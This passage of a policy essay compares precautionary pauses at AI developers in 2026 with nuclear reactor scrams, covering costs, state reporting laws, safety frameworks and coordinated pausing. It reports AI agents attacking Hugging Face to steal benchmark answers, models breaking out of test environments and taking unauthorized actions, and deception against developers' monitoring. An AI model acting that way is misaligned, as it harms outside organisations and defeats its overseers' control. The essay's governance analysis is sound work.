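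Anthropic then slowed down too. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

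Anthropic's delay is the better example of stopping in doubt, because OpenAI was responding to attacks that had already happened. But Anthropic's delay is harder to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, which would be expensive if the pause were a sham. Still, counting pauses would require first establishing when a company had planned to start.

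Anthropic is also trying out a routine 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A fixed wait does not depend on anyone noticing a danger, so a reluctant manager has less room to decide that a particular result is not worrying enough to justify a pause.

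### What a halt does to the usual measures

| Measure | Who keeps it | Which halts could worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and growth | The company, for its investors | Withdrawals at once, delayed training or releases later |
| Capability rankings and release dates | Independent testers and the press | Delayed training or releases, and sometimes withdrawals |
| Service availability | The company and its customers | Withdrawals |
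| Public lists of incidents | Researchers and volunteers | None directly, but announcing a halt may reveal an incident |
| Safety scorecards | Campaign and research groups | Probably none |

A pause could greatly reduce revenue at a fast-growing company. Suppose sales double every year because each new model brings in more customers, and a six-week delay pushes the whole growth path back by six weeks. Sales at any later date are 2^(−6/52), or about 92%, of what they would have been. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would lose nearly $800 million a year. If sales grow by 30% a year instead, the loss is about 3%, or $300 million. Both estimates are probably too high, since existing models continue to attract customers and staff can make up some of the lost time.

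Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay. According to Nolan, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is mild evidence that a short, well-explained delay need not alarm shareholders. Anthropic could easily afford to wait, since it had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public earlier that month, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not show that investors liked the delay, though. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors may have been buying because of rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed these rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. An opening price is also a poor guide to how investors will react if the new model is still not out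 in the spring.

Rankings of AI models don't adjust for why a model is late. A company keeps its existing scores while it pauses, but it falls in the rankings whenever a rival releases a better model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, and it leaves a company that was one month ahead about two weeks behind. No one appears to have measured how many customers a company loses by dropping a place for two weeks, and the number probably depends on how easily they can switch.

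Availability is a problem only if a developer withdraws a model that customers are using. Business contracts for online services often guarantee that the service will work for a certain share of the month, with a credit for the customer if it doesn't. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The forced withdrawal in June lasted 19 days, or more than 27,000 minutes. Whether a developer would owe anything for a withdrawal that long depends on the contract, which might cover the service as a whole rather than a particular model, or allow suspensions for safety or legal reasons. Customers could also leave without claiming a credit. Neither OpenAI's August pause nor Anthropic's delay took a model away from customers, so neither could have caused this kind of penalty.

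Public incident lists record things that went wrong, which doesn't normally include a decision to pause. The risk for a developer is that explaining a pause means describing the event that led to it. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that repaired the same weakness without announcing a pause might have had a cleaner public record, so the risk gives developers more reason to keep a pause quiet than to avoid pausing.

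A developer that pauses probably does better on safety scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that grade companies on their safety practices, has campaigned for a pause in AI development. A company that stops to improve its safeguards can expect some credit from such groups, although a grader might also ask why the safeguards were inadequate. Other critics also push Anthropic towards pausing. In November, days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

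Caution may also help a company hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how strong the effect is. A halt can also help with hiring only if the company makes it public.

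In the earlier decision model, C was the loss from stopping and m was the further penalty for having the stop counted. Most of a developer's losses fall under C. A company that delays a model loses sales and part of its lead even if nobody publishes a ranking. A ranking adds to m only if it drives away customers, investors or staff who would have tolerated the delay. An unfavourable headline also adds to m, while credit from safety groups and potential recruits reduces it. m could be negative for a company that announces a halt and explains it well.

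### Does a halt have to be reported?

The closest thing to an official count is the reporting of "critical safety incidents" under two state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws set a 24-hour limit if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

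The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
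- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. New York's version, in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines critical safety incidents the same way.

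The definition does not mention a halt. Deception is the only item on the list that requires no actual harm, and the developer must report what the model did whether or not the developer then stops it.

| What the developer finds | Must it report? |
|---|---|
| A strange test result that turns out to be harmless | No |
| Signs that an unreleased model could carry out serious cyberattacks | No |
| Stolen model weights, with nobody hurt | No |
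| A model that deceives staff in a test designed to provoke deception | No |
| A model that deceives staff in ordinary use to evade monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

*The answers are the same whether the developer halts or carries on.*

A halt can still lead indirectly to a report, because a company that stops a model and investigates may find deception it would otherwise have missed. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer there cannot avoid reporting just by declining to reach a conclusion. Under either law, though, a developer that never investigates may have nothing to report. The laws may therefore slightly discourage investigation, but they give a developer no reason to keep running a model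 once it knows about the deception.

The reports are also unlikely to cause public embarrassment. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, and the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, offers a confidential way to submit them. Officials may pass them to other parts of government. California must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Because so few developers are covered, readers may guess which company an incident concerns, but neither state will publish company-level figures that investors could compare as they might compare scram rates.

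The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow the definition is. OpenAI's models attacked the company while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been given. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, was less certain. It wrote that it "seems far from clear" whether the attack triggered the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. If officials do not require a report of this attack, they can hardly require one for a training run that someone stopped as a precaution.

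Legislators considered broader definitions of a reportable incident. The New York State Senate's original RAISE text included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer that halted because its safeguards had failed might have had to report the failure, even if nobody was hurt. In California, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to a State Assembly analysis. California's definition may widen again, since OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

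SB 53 could, however, penalise a company for failing to halt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to stop training under certain conditions but continues, it breaks the law. This makes such a promise more credible but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making one. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

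### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once had an explicit commitment to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, set stricter safety requirements for more capable models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic required specified safety and security measures at each level of capability. An early version of the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

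Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped the commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

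The argument against pausing has some force. A company that stops for a year while less careful rivals continue may contribute less to the danger but lose its influence over how others build AI. The argument is much weaker against a short delay that leaves the company near the front. It also favours the course that earns Anthropic more money, so outsiders have reason to be somewhat suspicious of it.

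Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. So the loss of the clause did not prevent a halt, but it left more to the judgement of executives, who also answer to shareholders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, external review of them, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

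The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a halt to further development at "Critical", its highest level of dangerous capability, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when it seemed that Astra might reach that level for cybersecurity, OpenAI suspended much of the work on it but allowed training and tests that met its strictest security requirements. The company also said it would revise the framework to cover all of training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, not simply as a reaction to the attack.

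At the same time, OpenAI introduced a more specific rule for its own researchers. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue a run. However, the rule applies only to particular runs and agents, and does not cover executives' decisions about when to delay a whole model.

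The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and since revised, gave the company more latitude. If a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or release, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a dangerous level without safeguards. Under that wording, a manager reluctant to pause could order more tests instead.

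## Does the reactor experience carry over to AI pauses?

The critics' argument about scrams is not specific to reactors. Whoever orders a stop bears the drawbacks, while the benefit is uncertain and goes largely to other people. If a measure counts every stop but not the danger it avoided, the person deciding will want to be more certain before stopping. An AI developer considering a precautionary halt could face the same pressure.

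Applying the scram-count argument to AI pauses is an inference, though researchers have drawn many other lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Most deal with weapons, international rivalry or treaties. A newer group draws on reactor regulation for guidance on risk management, oversight bodies, liability and incident reporting, but Hatz's summary of it does not mention indicators that might discourage a shutdown.

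### Testing the premises

Halting clearly hurts an AI developer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. But a developer can reduce the harm in ways that a reactor's owner cannot. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose that developers of the most capable (frontier) models pause together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. They repeat earlier advice to plan other work for the idle computers and to avoid promising release dates.

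The benefit of an AI pause is also uncertain, and a larger share of it goes to outsiders than with a reactor scram. A nuclear accident can wreck the owner's plant, as at Three Mile Island. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developer. If a company's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, stopping them ends that threat, much as a scram ends the chain reaction. But if the worry is that models in general are becoming too capable, a pause by one company may not remove the danger, because rivals can carry on. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

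The earlier decision model can take account of this. Let b be the share of the harm L that a halt would prevent and that the developer cares about, and let q be the chance that waiting ends in a halt anyway. The developer does better to halt when

bpL > (1 − q)(C + m).

The reactor example assumed b = 1. The table keeps the example's invented values of L = 1,000, C = 20 and m = 10.

| Case | Threshold with no count | Threshold if halts count |
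|---|---|---|
| Reactor (b = 1, q = 0.5) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| No automatic backup (b = 1, q = 0) | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| No backup, and b = 0.25 | 8.0% | 12.0% |

Counting halts raises the threshold by half in every row. In the last row, the developer's, this changes the decision over a range of four percentage points, compared with half a point at the reactor, so counting could suppress more halts there if doubtful cases are spread fairly evenly. Even without counting, the developer's threshold is 8%, because the developer ignores or cannot prevent three quarters of the harm and has no backup that might force a halt.

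The weakest premise is that a comparable measure penalises AI halts, since no count of them appears to exist and the publicity has been at least partly favourable. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's August pause a positive sign, and that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued more researchers would have left without it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as apparently competing to look the most attuned to safety. If such credit makes m −5, the threshold in the last row falls from 8% to 6%, and publicity encourages halts. The credit may not last once pauses are routine or investors start to lose money.

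Even without a regulator, a count of halts could still come to discourage them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO's inspections now influence premiums at the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. A hypothetical AI insurer that took halts as evidence of poor control could raise a developer's premium after each one. This would give m a cash value and penalise caution, even if the premium was meant to improve safety.

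### What is different at an AI company

The evidence from reactors was weakest on whether pressure on executives reaches the shift supervisor. At an AI company it may not need to reach anyone else, because executives themselves decide whether to delay a major model. They already know how a delay would affect sales and the company's lead. They also have no equivalent of the supervisor's licence and training, which give the supervisor clear authority to shut down the reactor. Both differences make pressure more likely to discourage pauses at an AI company than manual trips at a reactor.

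Written procedures also set the conditions for many reactor trips in advance, but few AI halts have such clear triggers. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and leave it undecided. Until developers agree on thresholds, most halts will resemble conservative manual trips, in which someone has to act on an ambiguous result.

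If a reactor crew waits too long, the protection system will usually shut the reactor down. Anthropic has built a similar system for individual tasks, which according to Nolan blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. No comparable system stops a company from training its next model. Without that backup, an executive has one less reason to halt early, because a halt isn't coming anyway. But a missed halt is also more dangerous, which should make a careful executive more willing to stop.

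Restarting is also less predictable after an AI pause than after a scram, when the crew follows known steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a halt that followed incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. By 1 September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the tests for restarting harder than those that trigger a pause. That is sensible for safety, but managers may be slower to begin a pause if they expect it to be hard to end.

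A reactor's tenth day offline costs about as much as its first, but each extra week of a pause may set an AI developer back more than the last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause agreed between the United States and China, points out that computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can need less time to reach the level at which AI development was frozen. By the same reasoning, a company that stops alone becomes easier to catch as its rivals' computers improve.

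Other differences make suppression less likely. A control room crew may have only minutes, while executives deciding whether to train or release a model can often take days and ask for outside advice. Executives can also choose to stop only the riskiest work, which makes C smaller. Their staff may support them too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

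Halts are also hard to turn into a rate. If company A stops four small training runs for a day each and company B stops one large run for six weeks, A has four times as many halts, but B has more than ten times as many halted days. Dividing by the number of runs or by the computing power involved could change the ranking again. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent of critical hours, so no threshold would mean much, although a journalist could still publish a raw total.

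Any effect of counting would be harder to detect for AI pauses than for reactor scrams, because there is less data. Hundreds of scrams were not enough to show whether counting them made reactor crews hesitate. Only a handful of precautionary AI halts in 2026 are publicly known, mostly at two companies, and each stopped something different.

### The case for keeping a record

Frequent halts may be a sign of poor control, as frequent scrams are. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who has the authority to stop AI systems, acknowledges that many interventions may show either vigilant supervision or weak control earlier in the process. A company that halts five times because its test environments keep leaking has a problem that its customers and regulators should know about.

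Other developers can also learn from a halt. A halt at one AI company might reveal that a widely used monitoring method misses a certain kind of deception, much as the manual trips at Salem revealed a broken automatic system.

Without records of pauses, outsiders may misjudge which companies are being cautious. Axios contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI over OpenAI's August pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents, so it had probably already stopped some work when the comparison appeared.

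A record could also help show whether a pause was made for safety or for commercial reasons. In a forum thread, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one commenter accused OpenAI of using a safety pause as an excuse for weak finances. That is only an accusation, and OpenAI had a real security incident to respond to. A dated record of the warning, the decision and the work that stopped would make such accusations easier to check.

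These are reasons to record halts, but none of them requires a score. The five leaks matter because of their cause, and from a count of five halts alone, a reader could not tell the company from one with unusually alert staff.

### Applying the reactor remedies

A record of AI pauses should separate voluntary halts from forced ones, much as Canada's forms separate manual from automatic trips. We can infer little about Anthropic's own caution from its forced withdrawal of two models in June, or about OpenAI's from its delay to the full release of GPT-5.6, which Fortune (2026) describes as forced. Some halts fall in between, as when a company stops because its published safety framework requires it. The record could name the rule or order, if there was one.

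Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary. The details Axios reports about Anthropic's summer halt illustrate what an entry might contain.

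| Item | Anthropic's halt in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reason | Unauthorised actions by its models in cybersecurity tests |
| Work stopped | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, some in-house tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| Length | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning |
| Purpose | Time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the test environments |
| Who proposed or opposed it | Missing from Axios' account |
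| Earlier warnings that led to no halt | Missing from Axios' account |

The last two items would be the most useful for finding hesitation, and a company has the most reason to leave them out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies publish how many decisions they stopped, but warn that "a count of stops is not a score". They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control. Publishing that number would reward companies for listening early, but staff could inflate it by raising trivial objections and then accepting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues do expect companies to manipulate two other figures they want published, the time taken to build a model and the time taken to check it. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

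They suggest pairing those figures with a rule, fixed in advance, about which checks a company must finish before its next major step. Like a written trip procedure, the rule would mean executives no longer had to justify each delay from scratch. They admit that this moves the discretion to whoever writes the rule and decides whether the company has met it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out a detailed scheme for a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it in force. Before restarting, the technical team would have to show the board evidence that the risks were tolerable. The paper recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power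 to halt runs. Its weaker alternative lets staff request a halt and requires a quick review.

The same paper recommends copying the NRC's procedure for employees who disagree with a technical decision. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case, and a stand-in can represent an employee who wants to stay anonymous. The paper notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the related point that a safety culture can make it legitimate for a junior operator to override a senior one, but that a company cannot install such a culture like a component.

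These measures do little for a chief executive who wants to delay a whole model and has to answer to shareholders. The board could extend them by promising in advance that a good-faith halt will not reduce executives' pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose a supervisor inside each company who could stop certain training runs and releases, and whom the company could not dismiss. Such a position would need a contract or a new law. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Congress has created no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt operations.

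A safe harbour is a rule that spares people a penalty if they meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American aviation schemes that offer limited immunity to people who voluntarily report safety problems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a 2014 European aviation regulation that makes reporting compulsory and protects reporters from punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

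All three concern incident reports, so applying them to halts is a further inference. A law could bar regulators from treating a decision to halt, or an honest record of it, as evidence of wrongdoing. The developer should remain liable for any negligence that made the halt necessary, just as a reactor crew should for mistakes it made before a trip.

A run that should have stopped but did no visible harm may leave no incident report, so finding missed halts requires a search. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that nuclear reporting rules cover some events that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if nothing failed and nobody needed the system. AI reporting rules could likewise cover a run that continued after a serious alarm.

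Developers already have some of the material for such reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. They also report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Reviewers could ask what the engineers knew in May and whether anyone suggested stopping. As at reactors, some reviewers should see only the evidence available at the time.

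Such a review might find that nobody had hesitated. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that before Three Mile Island, staff worked around minor faults until the workarounds became standard practice. If AI researchers come to see strange model behaviour as normal, they will not think of halting, and a different way of counting halts will not help.

An industry body could keep these records confidential and compare companies without ranking them publicly, roughly as INPO did with its evaluations. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can serve an important function for AI. But companies have to join, and even in the nuclear industry some newcomers may not. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several reactor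 start-ups have not committed to INPO's programmes.

### Pausing together

None of these remedies stops rivals from advancing while one developer pauses. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, however, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The model's developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising, but think the law should eventually require developers to pause.

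In the worked example, suppose that pausing together halves C to 10 and doubles b to 0.5. The threshold for halting then falls from 12% to 4%, even if halts are still counted. Abolishing the count without coordination lowers the threshold only to 8%. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that competition could be a bigger obstacle than any count.

Coordination might also raise m for the developer whose model failed, since its failure would stop the whole industry. That developer would have a strong incentive not to find the danger. Alaga and Schuett expect that some developers may train models to pass the tests without making them safer, and they suggest keeping the test data private and using varied tests. Pate similarly feared that technicians would calibrate instruments to avoid trips. A shared auditor would also take the decision to trigger a pause away from the company with the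 most to lose.

Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might also abuse the scheme by triggering a pause dishonestly, either to hold back competitors if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. Repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a justified alarm.

American competition law is a further obstacle. Felstead explains that a company pausing on its own runs little legal risk, but courts could treat a binding agreement between competitors as an illegal limit on output, whatever its safety benefits. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though courts might still reject them. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, but Felstead sees no sign that one is imminent. He favours a narrow legal route for safety agreements, with conditions to stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.
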